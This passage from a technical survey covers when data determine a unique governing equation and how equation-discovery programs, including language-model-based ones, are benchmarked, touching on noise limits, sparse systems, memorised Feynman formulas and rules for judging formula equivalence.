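| Polynomial or algebraic | No polynomial relation among the quantities holds throughout | Necessary and sufficient |
| Analytic (equal to their Taylor series near each point) | The recorded values of g fill a region with some volume | Sufficient |
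| All continuous or all smooth functions | The recorded values come arbitrarily close to every point of the whole space | Necessary and sufficient |

Data can fit only one linear equation but more than one polynomial equation. For example, the wave u = sin(x + t) solves uₜ = uₓ, and no other linear equation for uₜ in terms of u and uₓ fits. But sin² + cos² = 1, so u² + uₓ² − 1 is always zero, and the wave also solves uₜ = uₓ + u² + uₓ² − 1.

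Soliton data can't single out one equation for a similar reason. A search for the Korteweg–de Vries equation has to consider w and its first three derivatives, so it works in a four-dimensional space. All four quantities depend only on x − ct, so their recorded values form a curve in that space. A curve has no volume, and a polynomial can be zero along it without being zero everywhere.

Whether the equation is unique also depends on which quantities the user allows in it. The function u = (x + bt)eᵃᵗ solves only one analytic equation in u and uₓ, namely uₜ = au + buₓ. If the user also allows uₓₓ, which is zero everywhere for this function, any multiple of it can be added to the equation and the function will still solve it.

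The last two rows of the table show how much a search gains by considering only formulas. Smooth functions can agree on the recorded region and differ outside it, but analytic functions that agree on any region with volume agree everywhere. Formulas built from sums, products, sines and exponentials are analytic, so in principle exact data from a small region determine the whole equation. This guarantee does not extend to noisy data. The pendulum readings, for example, could hardly distinguish sin x from x − x³/6, although the two are different analytic functions.

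### Testing for uniqueness with noisy data

To test for uniqueness among linear equations, Scholl and colleagues build a matrix with one column per quantity and one row per measured point. They then compute its smallest singular value, which is zero exactly when some weighted sum of the columns is zero. Errors in the estimated derivatives can make this value nonzero even when such a sum exists. For u = exp(x − 3t), uₓ equals u, so uₜ = −3u and uₜ = −3uₓ both hold, and the value should be zero. But when the program estimated uₓ from neighbouring noise-free readings, the value was 10. Scholl and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with increasingly accurate derivative formulas and check whether the value falls exponentially towards zero.

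Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok (2024), in *Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, extend the test to noisy data. They use a theorem by Hermann Weyl, according to which an error matrix of size ε shifts each singular value by at most ε. Let ρ be the smallest singular value divided by the largest, and let C be a lower bound on the true largest one. If the equation is not unique, then

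ρ ≤ ε/(C − ε)

so a ρ above this limit proves that it is unique. A second limit works in the other direction: a ρ below it rules out uniqueness, provided that the smallest singular value of a unique equation would exceed some known amount. When ρ rules out neither possibility, the test gives no verdict.

Differentiation amplifies noise. For readings spaced h apart, the error that noise causes in a third derivative grows as 1/h³. With a spacing of 0.01, noise of 0.001 in the readings can produce errors of around 1,000 in wₓₓₓ. A wider spacing reduces this error but makes the derivative formula less accurate.

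In simulations with linear equations, Hauger and colleagues could recognise a unique equation until the noise level reached 10⁻¹, but a non-unique one only up to about 10⁻⁵. For algebraic and analytic equations, the limits were about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. The test is therefore least reliable when the equation is not unique, which is when a scientist most needs a warning, and few instruments are accurate to one part in a billion. The limits also contain constants that the user rarely knows. Hauger and colleagues estimated several of them from the same noisy data, so in practice the result is weaker than the word "proves" suggests.

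### Sparse systems

In a linear system of ordinary differential equations, each of d variables changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of all d. The system is written x′ = Ax, where A is the d × d matrix of weights. Earlier theorems showed that one exact trajectory determines A for almost every A. However, Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025) point out in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* that "almost every" refers to dense matrices, where hardly any weight is exactly zero. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that a trajectory determines A in the many real systems where most weights are zero. A gene, for example, usually responds to only a few others.

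Suppose two of the variables stay constant at 3 and 6 because nothing influences them. Twice the first minus the second is then zero throughout the recording, so adding any multiple of this difference to another variable's equation leaves the fit unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from this trajectory which of the two constant variables drives the others. A different starting point changes which combination equals zero, but there is always one that does.

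If each weight is zero independently with probability p, nothing influences a given variable with probability pᵈ. The probability that this happens to at least two variables is

1 − (1 − pᵈ)ᵈ − dpᵈ(1 − pᵈ)ᵈ⁻¹

Casolo and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the system is unidentifiable from any single trajectory. For ten variables, the bound is 0.00004 if half the weights are zero on average, 0.29 if 80% are, and 0.91 if 90% are. When the number of variables d is large, the probability rises abruptly as the expected fraction of zero weights, p, passes 1 − (ln d)/d, where each variable has about ln d influences on average. Almost every system sparser than this is unidentifiable.

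Some published gene networks exceed this sparsity threshold. One for the bacterium *E. coli* has 1,222 genes and a sparsity of about 0.999, compared with a threshold of about 0.994. A poplar network with 1,690 genes has a sparsity of about 0.997, compared with 0.996. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because real networks are not random and gene activity is not linear. The theorem also allows a variable to have no effect on its own rate of change, but if every gene product decays at its own random rate, all the diagonal weights are non-zero and exact unidentifiability has probability zero.

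Even when only one matrix fits a trajectory exactly, a wrong matrix can fit it closely for a long time if the trajectory starts near one that several matrices fit exactly. Casolo and colleagues ran SINDy and a neural-network method on simulated systems and kept only the estimates that reproduced the observed trajectory well. Even among these, the estimated pattern of zero and non-zero weights was generally less accurate for sparser systems.

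### How many experiments it takes

Data from more starting points solves the problem for linear systems. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (Pan and Bölcskei, 2026) proves that d trajectories determine a linear system if their starting points span the d-dimensional space, and that two different systems can fit the same data if the starting points do not span it. In its two-variable example, both systems contain x′ = x, but one has y′ = x + y and the other y′ = 5x + y. If x starts at zero, it stays there, and y grows as eᵗ in both systems. This is compatible with the earlier theorems, in which one trajectory is enough for almost all dense systems but not necessarily for every one.

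Learning a nonlinear system takes far more data. Pan and Bölcskei consider all systems x′ = F(x) in d variables in which F changes no faster than a given rate. They show that their method can learn F to within an error of ε from a number of trajectories proportional to ε⁻²ᵈ, if the measurement and fitting errors are small. With three variables, halving the error multiplies this number by 64. Their simulations suggest that a sharper analysis would lower this figure.

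The choice of experiment can matter more than the number of experiments. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare two laws for an object circling a fixed centre. Under one, the attraction falls with the square of the distance, as in gravity; under the other, it grows in proportion to the distance, as with a spring. If both attractions equal 1 at radius 1, an object moving at speed 1 on that circle follows the same path at the same times under either law. Recording the orbit for longer therefore cannot distinguish the laws. Every procedure limited to this orbit has a worst-case squared error of at least a quarter of the squared distance between the laws, however many observations it uses.

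Releasing the object from rest at radius 2 separates them, since the initial acceleration is 0.25 under the inverse-square law and 2 under the spring law. Yuan and Liu calculated how many releases an experimenter needs to choose correctly 99% of the time, if each release gives one reading of the radius with noise of 0.1:

| Release radius | Time of reading | Difference between the predicted radii | Releases needed |
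|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.304 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.138 | 12 |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.035 | 179 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.083 | 32 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.018 | 679 |
| About 1.03 | 0.6 | 0 | No number is enough |

In the last row, the two objects follow different paths but happen to be at the same radius when the experimenter looks.

Choosing between two known laws is easier than learning an unknown F. When the experimenter knows only limits on F's size and rate of change, Yuan and Liu prove that the minimum cost of the experiments is proportional to ε^(−(d+4)/2), where ε is the mean squared error and d counts the state variables and any controls. This holds even if the experimenter chooses each experiment based on earlier results. With d = 1, halving the typical error, √ε, multiplies the cost by 32, or by 8 if an instrument can measure the rate of change directly. These are worst-case costs for a very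 broad class of functions, and an experimenter who can justify a short list of candidate formulas will usually spend much less.

An uncalibrated instrument can add an ambiguity that no choice of applied force removes. Suppose that x′ = −x + gu, where u is a force the experimenter controls, and that the instrument shows cx, with g and c both unknown. If x starts at zero in every experiment, the readings depend only on the product cg, so doubling g and halving c leaves them unchanged. A reading taken at a known non-zero value of x determines c, and g can then be calculated from cg.

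### Completing a model that is partly known

Often scientists trust most of an equation and want data to supply only a missing term. Morina and Holler (2026), in *On uniqueness in structured model learning*, study equations of the form

uₜ = F(t, u, φ) + f(t, u)

where F is the known part, φ stands for its unknown physical parameters, and f is the missing term. Even perfect measurements determine f only at the values of u that occurred, and only if they also pin down φ. Morina and Holler obtain a unique answer by adding a rule: among all the solutions that match the data, take the one with the smallest penalty. In their basic example, the penalty on f is its squared size, integrated over a chosen range, plus its steepest slope. They prove that exactly one solution minimises the total penalty, and that suitable neural networks approach it as the measurements become complete and the noise vanishes.

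This unique answer may not be the true one. Suppose that F is zero, the missing term is really f(u) = u², and the recording covers values of u from 0 to 1. The penalised solution equals u² over that range. Beyond 1, the squared size is smallest if f returns to zero quickly. A descent with a steepness of 2 adds nothing to the second part of the penalty, because f has already reached that steepness at u = 1. The solution therefore falls in a straight line to zero at u = 1.5 and stays there. At u = 2 it is 0, while the true term is 4. Morina and Holler state that the penalty determines f away from the observed states. It also determines how the total is divided between F and f when the data do not. The method assumes that F is correct, so f and φ will absorb any mistake in it.

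### The noise level beyond which no method succeeds

Noise can hide an equation that perfect data would identify. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) generated finite data sets from known formulas, added increasing amounts of noise, and checked whether the true formula was still the most probable one given the data, or equivalently the one with the shortest description length. At low noise it was, but above a certain noise level a simpler formula became more probable.

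A rough calculation shows where the transition comes from. Compare the true formula with a constant, which is the simplest rival. Let V be the variance of the true values across the n measured points and σ² the variance of the noise. The true formula leaves an error variance of σ² and the constant leaves V + σ². If both estimate the noise from the data, the true formula's log-likelihood is higher by about (n/2) log(1 + V/σ²). Let K be the number of extra nats it takes to state the true formula and its constants. The true formula wins only if its advantage exceeds K, which means

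σ² < V/(e^(2K/n) − 1)

With K = 20 and 100 readings, the noise can be up to 1.4 times as large as the variation in the signal before a constant scores better than the true formula. With 1,000 readings and the same K, it can be about 5 times as large. The actual limits may be lower, because a formula of intermediate complexity could outscore the true one before the constant does.

The claim that no method can succeed beyond the transition rests on Bayes' theorem. If the prior correctly describes how often each formula occurs, the posterior is the actual probability that each one produced the data, so any choice other than the most probable formula will be wrong more often. More readings or better prior knowledge can help, but a better search cannot, because the difficulty no longer lies in finding the true formula among the candidates. Someone who knows that a constant formula is physically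 impossible has a different prior and therefore a different limit, so "no method" means no method with the same data and background information.

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found that choosing the most probable formula predicted new data optimally on both sides of the transition, even though the formula chosen above it was false. Near the transition, every approach they tried predicted poorly.

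### Different reactions with the same equations

In chemistry, an equation can be entirely correct and still leave the mechanism open. Under the standard law of mass action, each reaction proceeds at a rate proportional to the product of the concentrations of its ingredients. Suppose that a molecule A breaks into two pieces, and consider two mechanisms:

- Every A splits into one B and one C, with rate constant k.
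- Some A split into two B and others into two C, each with rate constant k/2.

In both cases, the concentrations a, b and c obey

a′ = −ka, b′ = ka, c′ = ka

An equation search that returns these equations has fully succeeded, but the chemist still does not know what happens to a single molecule of A. Trying new starting concentrations cannot help, because the equations are the same for every starting concentration.

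Craciun and Pantea (2008), in *Identifiability of chemical reaction networks*, give the general condition. Two networks can produce the same equations if their reactions start from the same combinations of ingredients and, for each combination, some positive weighted sum of the net changes in one network equals such a sum in the other. Here, losing one A and gaining one B and one C is the average of the two changes in the second mechanism. For the same reason, a chemist who already knows the network may be unable to determine its rate constants from the data. If all three reactions take place, many different sets of rate constants give the equations above.

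Counting molecules can distinguish the mechanisms. If a chemist starts with 100 molecules of A and waits until all have split, the first mechanism always yields exactly 100 of B. The second yields 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. In a test tube with 10²⁰ molecules, the variation is one part in ten billion, far too small to detect by measuring concentration.

### Underdetermination in philosophy

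Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that a physicist can never test a hypothesis in isolation. To derive a prediction, the physicist must also make assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is false. The uncalibrated instrument is a small example, since the experimenter can keep a wrong value of g by adjusting c.

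W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that people can maintain any statement, whatever the evidence, if they make drastic enough changes to their other beliefs. This is hard to dispute as a point about logic, but it does not make all the resulting systems of belief equally reasonable. Someone who keeps the transport equation by inventing a new instrument fault for every taller wave has a worse theory than someone who adopts the Korteweg–de Vries equation.

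In the best-known reply, *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991), Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that two theories are empirically equivalent only relative to the instruments and background knowledge of the time. Instruments and knowledge change, so the equivalence may not last. The cases above mostly support this argument: a collision distinguishes the two wave equations, a release from rest distinguishes the two laws of attraction, and counting molecules distinguishes the two reactions. But the argument does not guarantee that a distinguishing experiment will ever be feasible, and a scientist who has to choose an equation now may have only the ambiguous recording.

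They also argued that theories with the same observable consequences can have unequal support, because evidence can support a theory that does not itself imply that evidence. For example, continental drift implies both that regions of the Earth once had very different climates and that the magnetism of old rocks points in different directions from today's. Magnetic measurements therefore support the theory of drift, and through it the claim about climate, although that claim alone implies nothing about magnetism. The same reasoning applies to the soliton. Physicists can derive the Korteweg–de Vries equation from the mechanics of shallow water, which a great deal of independent evidence supports. That evidence favours it over the transport equation even when both fit the only recording. A program given only the recording cannot use this evidence unless someone builds it into the search.

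The first of these replies does not defeat Kyle Stanford's argument in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), because the argument does not need rivals that are equivalent forever. Stanford points out that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when no one had yet thought of a serious alternative that the evidence at the time supported equally well. His main cases are nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Darwin's. If this has happened often, eliminating every known rival is weak evidence for the theory that remains.

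Equation searches partly address this worry because they examine far more alternatives than a person could. But they build every equation from the quantities and operations on the user's list, so they leave out any equation that needs something else, just as the alternatives Darwin conceived of left out modern genetics.

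## Experiments with a planted equation

With real measurements, nobody can look up the true equation to check a search's result, so researchers test equation searches on data they make themselves. They choose a formula, compute its values at many points, usually add random noise, and give the program only the resulting numbers. They can then check the program's answer against the equation they planted.

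### Two scores for every answer

With a planted equation, a program can be scored separately on prediction and on symbolic recovery. The prediction score measures how well its formula predicts readings, usually ones withheld from the search. The recovery score records whether the formula is equivalent to the planted equation, which can be hard to judge.

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) names the four possible outcomes. A "verified recovery" is a formula that passes both tests, and a "failed discovery" is one that fails both. A "predictive alternative" predicts well but has the wrong form, like the cubic for the pendulum. An "unstable recovery" has the right form but predicts badly, for instance because small errors in its constants grow over time.

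Designing a program to do better at either recovering the planted equation or predicting data can make it worse at the other. Zheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC-SR*, describe a program that starts its search from sketches proposed by a neural network. They trained the network on artificial formulas and deliberately left out extra scale factors and offsets. These can improve the fit, but they can also add terms that the planted equation lacks. The program had the highest recovery rate on all the test sets they tried, and came first or second on prediction.

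The range of the planted data also affects how well a wrong equation can fit. The most widely used test set consists of 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and its original version draws the variables from narrow ranges. Zheng and colleagues explain that a polynomial can reach an almost perfect R² on data from an exponential law over such ranges. A later version, SRSD-Feynman, uses physically realistic values that cover several orders of magnitude, which makes it harder for a local approximation to fit well.

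Failures in these experiments are better evidence than successes of how a program will perform on real data. Planted formulas are short, and experimenters build them from operations that the program can usually use. The noise, if there is any, is typically independent and Gaussian with the same size at every point, which is the kind of noise squared error is suited to. Data are often plentiful too. A program that finds the equation under these conditions may still fail on measurements from a drifting instrument, or when the true equation needs an operation missing from its list. But if it fails on easy data, there is little reason to trust it on harder data. *SRBench*, Cava Lab's long-running comparison of equation searches, lists small problems and toy data sets among the field's weaknesses.

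### The number 31 plus noise

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo planted the constant equation y = 31. They generated 10, 100 or 1,000 readings with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, 0.5, 5 or 50, which gives twelve combinations. Each reading came with a value of x, which had no effect on y. They then ran PySR, with its default settings, and the Bayesian machine scientist, which looks for the formula with the shortest description length. The Bayesian program's prior reflects how often each operation occurs in a collection of real formulas.

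The Bayesian program returned a constant in every case, although noise moved its estimate away from 31. PySR always returned a more complex formula, even with 1,000 readings and the lowest noise.

PySR's preference for fit over simplicity partly explains the failure, but the rule that picks one formula from the Pareto front makes it certain. The rule is meant to find an "elbow", where a little more complexity brings a large drop in error. It scores each formula by how much the logarithm of the error falls from the previous formula on the front, divided by the number of nodes added. The simplest formula has no predecessor, so it scores zero. Every later formula has a lower error than the one before it, so it scores above zero even if it has only fitted noise, and the rule can therefore never select a constant.

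The other experiment used a straight line, y = −2.3 + 4.1x, as the planted equation, with the same sample sizes and noise levels. PySR found the line when the noise was low. At high noise it overfitted badly, even with many readings, and the resulting error was not always small compared with the noise. The Bayesian program generally found the line but sometimes returned a simpler equation at high noise.

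Guimerà and Sales-Pardo defend those simpler answers by arguing that noise dominates the prediction error anyway. A calculation supports them when readings are few. Suppose that x is spread evenly over an interval of length 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 50. The line then has a variance of about 140, compared with 2,500 for the noise. With 10 readings, including the slope raises the log-likelihood by only about 1 on average, while BIC's penalty for it is 1.15. Leaving the slope out adds 140 to the expected squared prediction error, but estimating it adds 250, so the constant predicts better. With 1,000 readings, including the slope raises the log-likelihood by about 28 and the penalty is only 3.45, so omitting it is no longer justified.

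One could argue in PySR's defense that the search succeeded and only the final choice went wrong, because the program returns its whole Pareto front, which will normally include a fitted constant as the best one-node formula. Users can also change the defaults. For example, *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model choose PySR's operators, limit how PySR nests them, and supply formulas as starting guesses.

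The reply is right about the search. A user could apply BIC to the front, and with 1,000 readings a formula with two extra constants would have to cut the squared error by about 1.4% to beat the constant. That would rule out most of the false formulas, although a large search may still find one that passes by chance. Restricting the operators would help less, because the default rule would still reject the constant in favour of whatever else was on the front. Many users, and any automated system that reads only the formula PySR recommends, will get the wrong equation unless someone changes the rule.

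The experiment is stronger evidence against PySR's default than for the Bayesian program. A program that only averaged the readings would also have scored twelve out of twelve on the constant. The straight line is a slightly better test, but both planted equations suit a method that prefers simple formulas, and the noise was exactly the kind the method assumes.

### Equations that a language model may remember

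Many recent searches use a large language model to propose formulas. Feynman's equations are usually in the model's training text, so an experimenter who plants one of them has not really hidden it. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared the progress of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on familiar and unfamiliar problems. On the Feynman equations, its error dropped sharply within the first few attempts. They took this as a sign that the model was reproducing memorized formulas, since a real search would improve more gradually.

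They built 239 new problems in two parts. For the first, LSR-Transform, they took a Feynman equation, chose one of its inputs as the new output, and solved for it. For example, the kinetic energy equation E = mv²/2 would become v = √(2E/m). This produced 111 problems with descriptions and meaningful variable names. They kept the new equations about as complex as the originals and removed those that a language model could solve without data.

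The second part, LSR-Synth, covers reaction rates, population growth, oscillators and the stretching of materials. The builders had a language model, GPT-4o, suggest both standard terms for each subject and unusual ones, such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴) for the rate at which a chemical of concentration A reacts. They combined the two kinds into equations, checked that a numerical solver could handle them, used GPT-4o again to check that they were new, and had two experts judge whether they were plausible. The final set has 128 problems, though later papers count 129.

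The best program on LSR-Transform in 2025 was LLM-SR, in which a language model writes formulas as short programs and an optimiser fits their constants. It recovered 35 of the 111 equations (31.5%). On LSR-Synth, the best result in any subject was 28.1%, for materials. GPT-4o-mini recovered eight of the LSR-Transform equations without seeing any data, so the filter against memorised answers had missed some.

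The searches often predicted accurately without recovering the equation. LaSR, which combines a language model with evolutionary search, predicted accurately on 50.5% of the LSR-Transform problems but recovered only 6.3% of the equations. LLM-SR predicted accurately on fewer problems, 39.6%, but recovered five times as many equations.

A conventional search can do better than these first results suggested. In *Think like a Scientist* (2026), PySR recovered 37.8% of the equations in LSR-Transform when it had many iterations and a long list of operators, which was more than LLM-SR recovered. The paper's own agent overtook PySR only when the agent had three attempts at each problem, recovering 42.3%. PySR's average normalised error was about 0.28, roughly thirty times LLM-SR's, even though PySR found more of the true equations. A few very bad failures can raise an average like this, so it is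 a poor measure of how often a program finds the right form.

### Removing the names

By October 2026, recovery on LSR-Transform had risen to 93.69%. The program responsible was SRHarness from Tsinghua University, which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 described in 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026). SRHarness is a set of tools around a language model, in this case DeepSeek-v4-flash. It gives the model standard routines for analysing data, fitting constants and searching for formulas. It also stores every candidate with its evidence, so that the model can return to an old idea after its conversation has moved on, and it manages when to continue, branch or restart. (The same group's MechBench tests whether programs can find mechanisms as well as equations.)

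The group then removed the scientific background and replaced the meaningful variable names, leaving the numbers as they were. Recovery fell to 72.97%.

| Program | Recovery with names and context | Recovery without them |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini | 31.5% | Not reported |
| PySR | 37.8% | Same, since it does not use them |
| SR-Scientist | 62.2% | 39.6% |
| SRHarness with DeepSeek-v4-flash | 93.7% | 73.0% |
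| Codex with DeepSeek-v4-flash | Not reported | 20.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 68.5% |

Without names, SRHarness recovered 81 equations, down from 104. SR-Scientist, an earlier agent that also analyses data and tests its own formulas, fell from 69 to 44, which is close to PySR's 42. That comparison is rough because the PySR figure comes from a different experiment with its own computing budget. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did much worse than PySR when it ran on the DeepSeek model and much better when it ran on GPT-5.5.

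The 21-point fall is too large to be an accident of one run. In other tests on the anonymous problems, full versions of SRHarness scored 79.28% and 74.47%, a difference of about five points. The model had probably recognised some of the 23 lost equations. LSR-Transform is especially vulnerable to this, because a model that remembers the textbook equation needs only algebra to get the planted one.

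But names also help even when the search does not recall a formula. A variable called "angle" suggests a sine, and one called "mass" is unlikely to appear inside a logarithm on its own. A physicist would use such hints, and it is legitimate for a search to use them too. The fall of 21 points therefore reflects the loss of both recognised answers and ordinary scientific knowledge, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

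The 81 remaining equations may not all be discoveries from data either. *A-SR* (2026) points out that a rearranged equation can keep a recognisable pattern. For example, the square root of 1 − v²/c² from relativity looks much the same with the variables renamed, and a model trained on thousands of examples of it may try it early.

*LLM-ACES* (2026) found a similar effect in ODEBench, a collection of 63 known systems of differential equations. Removing the names made the task significantly harder, and the program's error stopped improving at around 10⁻⁴. The paper also reports exact recovery of 31 out of 120 Feynman equations and 17 of the ODEBench systems, and interprets this as a sign of recall. These recoveries are weaker evidence than the effect of removing names or the speed with which Llama found the familiar formulas, because PySR cannot recall textbook formulas and also recovers many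 equations exactly.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong form

LSR-Synth avoids the problem of remembered answers more directly because its complete equations are new, although their parts are familiar. In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked whether a search without any scientific knowledge could solve the same problems.

Their program uses a fixed list of terms, with 10 for problems with one variable, 30 for two and 60 for three. The list contains powers, sines, exponentials, logarithms, roots and some products. The program starts with the variables and tries adding each remaining term, refitting all the constants every time. It keeps the term that reduces the training error most, and repeats this for up to five rounds. It stops early if the best addition reduces the error by less than 0.1% or if the fit is already nearly perfect. Apart from these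 limits, the program doesn't penalize complicated formulas, so its search is close to one scored only by fit.

| Program | Accurate predictions | Symbolic recovery |
|---|---|---|
| uDSR | 29.5% | 0.8% |
| PySR | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| LLM-SR | 41.1% | 5.4% |
| SR-Scientist | 63.6% | 7.8% |
| Fixed list of terms | 77.7% | 19.8% |

A program gets credit for accurate predictions if they are within 1% of the true value at more than 95% of the test points in the sampled range. The fixed list beat the best published results that Yao and colleagues collected for the other four programs on both measures. But on well over half the problems, the fixed list predicted accurately without recovering the equation.

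Useless extra terms do not explain that gap. The judge, a language model, could set the coefficients of such terms to zero, so a formula that contained the whole true equation plus extra terms could still pass. Most of the formulas that failed could not be turned into the true equation this way. The judge compared each formula with the true equation ten times, and a single "no" meant failure. Some correct formulas may have failed as a result, but it would take a great many to account for a gap of 58 percentage points.

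Adding terms proposed by a language model rarely solved more problems, and it helped substantially only after Yao and colleagues had cut the fixed list down to polynomials. They conclude that LSR-Synth remains a good test of fitting and combining terms, but a high score does not show that a language model contributed scientific knowledge. A new equation can consist entirely of familiar terms, and an ordinary search can find it if those terms are on its list.

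Later accuracy figures need the same caution, because they measure predictions within the sampled range and not how often the equation had the right form. HarnessSR, which Li and colleagues built and which is unrelated to SRHarness, reached a mean accuracy of 61.33% on LSR-Synth across three language models, lower than the fixed list. SRHarness reached 95.52% with a newer DeepSeek model.

Such numbers can depend heavily on the details of scoring. The program in *Coupled Harness–Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) produced equations that scored 79.1% when every test point counted, and the same equations scored 96.1% when the scorer ignored the worst 5% of points. Shojaee and colleagues originally required every point to be within 10%, so comparisons between their figures and later ones are unreliable.

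Recovery on LSR-Synth has improved too. Xia, Zhu and Yan (2026) report that their program FunctionEvolve, using Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 107 of the 129 equations (82.9%) when it could offer fifty answers to each problem, and 72 (55.8%) when only one answer counted. For the other 35, the true form was among the fifty answers but was not the program's single answer. A scientist with real data has no planted equation to check the answers against, so the lower figure is closer to what a user would experience.

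Xia and colleagues also found that some of the materials problems are not properly identifiable because their variables are collinear, meaning that one is nearly a straight-line function of the others. If temperature always rises in step with strain in the data, a search cannot determine which of them belongs in a term. Low recovery on such problems is partly due to the data, which may help explain why LLM-SR with Llama predicted accurately on 88.1% of the materials problems in 2025 but recovered only 4.1% of the equations.

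### Correct forms with bad scores

Searches also make the opposite error of discarding a correct form because they fitted its constants badly. Suppose the planted equation is sin 10x, x runs from 0 to 2π, and the search has correctly proposed sin ax. An optimiser that only takes steps that reduce the error will reach a = 10 if it starts between about 9.3 and 10.7. If it starts further away, it stops at one of the error's many shallow local minima. At the nearest of these, around a = 8.8 and a = 11.2, the mean squared error is about 0.87. A formula that always gives zero has an error of only 0.5, so the search would rank that formula above the correct form.

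Wang and colleagues refitted discarded candidates from LLM-SR's runs on the 129 LSR-Synth problems. Of these, 22.16% (65.75% in the worst run) proved better than the formula the search had kept. Those candidates had received worse scores than they deserved, but some would still be false formulas that happen to fit well.

Their remedy, SAGE-Fit, replaces only the routine that fits the constants. It first separates out constants that only multiply or add. In c sin(ax + b), for example, least squares gives the best c directly once a and b are fixed, so the optimiser searches for two constants instead of three. It then chooses starting points that produce different curves. Random starting values can waste effort because values that are far apart can give the same curve, as with sin x and sin(x + 2π). Finally, it improves each starting point with a method that uses the curvature of the error.

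To compare fitting routines, Wang and colleagues took 200 formulas that had each improved the score during a real search. They counted a formula as lost if a routine's error was much worse than the best error any routine achieved. The common method, which starts from a single point, lost 70.0% of the formulas. The same method started from several points lost 54.5%, and SAGE-Fit lost 9.5%. The real losses could be higher, because a formula that every routine fitted badly does not count as lost.

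They then put SAGE-Fit into four existing programs and gave each version 30 minutes per problem. Converted into numbers of equations, their recovery rates on LSR-Synth are:

| Program | Equations recovered with its own fitting routine, out of 129 | With SAGE-Fit |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 5 | 15 |
| uDSR | 4 | 7 |
| LaSR | 2 | 10 |
| LLM-SR | 10 | 16 |

For a fair comparison, they also used SAGE-Fit to refit the final formulas of the original versions. Since both versions had a good final fit, the gains come from better guidance during the search. SAGE-Fit took about 0.57 seconds per formula, compared with 0.16 for the single-start method, but the more reliable scores were worth the extra time.

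Even so, each of the four programs missed at least 113 of the 129 equations. The two that use a language model ran on a small one, Qwen2.5-7B, and a stronger model might have proposed more of the correct forms. Better fitting improved prediction more than recovery. On the chemistry problems, LLM-SR's prediction accuracy rose from 33.3% to 60.6%, while its recovery rate rose only from 8.3% to 11.1%.

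## How to decide whether two equations are the same

Every recovery rate in the previous section depends on a rule for when the program's formula counts as the planted equation. If the experimenter planted sin²x and the search returns 1 − cos²x, it has succeeded completely, but a check that compares symbols would mark it wrong. A check that accepts any formula within 0.001 of the planted values makes the opposite mistake, because it would accept x − x³/6 for the pendulum. The usual rules disagree even about very short formulas:

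| Criterion | sin²x and 1 − cos²x | sin x and 3 sin x | sin x and sin 2x | sin x and x − x³/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| The difference simplifies to zero | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| Equal up to a constant offset or factor | Same | Same | Different | Different |
| Same form when constants are ignored | Same | Same | Same | Different |
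| Values within 0.001 between −0.5 and 0.5 | Same | Different | Different | Same |

All of these rules compare equations only, so two reaction networks that produce the same equations would pass every one of them.

### Comparing formulas by algebra

Comparing two formulas as text never accepts a wrong formula, but it rejects x + x + x when the correct formula is written as 3x. Most checkers therefore subtract one formula from the other and simplify the difference with a computer algebra system, usually the Python library SymPy. If the difference simplifies to zero, the formulas are equal.

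Fitted constants complicate this. One planted equation used by Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026), in *Complex Equation Learner*, was (0.53 − 2.94x)/(2.32x + 1.80). Their program returned

0.79672x/(−x − 0.77586) − 0.47051 − 0.5935/(−x − 0.77586)

Putting this equation over a common denominator and multiplying the top and bottom by 2.32 gives the planted equation, with every constant correct to within 0.0001. The difference between the two equations is not exactly zero, so a checker has to round the constants or allow some tolerance.

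SRBench uses a looser rule, which accepts a formula f for a planted equation g if f − g is a constant or f/g is a non-zero constant. This is reasonable when the scale and zero point of the measurements are arbitrary, but it would also accept a law of gravity that makes every force ten times too strong. The rule is also inconsistent, because it allows an offset or a factor but not both. It matches cos 2x with −cos 2x (a factor of −1), −cos 2x with 1 − cos 2x (an offset of 1), and 1 − cos 2x with sin²x (a factor of 2), but it does not match cos 2x with sin²x.

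SRBench's code also ignores terms with coefficients below 10⁻⁴, according to *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues, 2024). This removes harmless terms left over from fitting, but which terms it removes depends on the units of the variables. The code would keep the term 0.002x² with x in metres but drop it with x in millimetres, because the coefficient becomes 2 × 10⁻⁹.

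For LLM-SRBench, Shojaee and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o judge whether two formulas had the same form once their constants were removed. A language model can compare a formula written as a Python program with one written as ordinary algebra. Two of the researchers also judged 130 problems and agreed with GPT-4o on 94.6% of them. That agreement is good, but errors matter more when few equations are recovered. The best program recovered 4 of the 36 chemistry equations, and an error rate of 5.4% would mean about two wrong verdicts among those 36.

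Ignoring constants can also hide a difference in behaviour. The formulas x − x³/6 and x + x³/6 share the form ax + bx³, but the first describes a spring that softens as it stretches, while the second describes a spring that stiffens.

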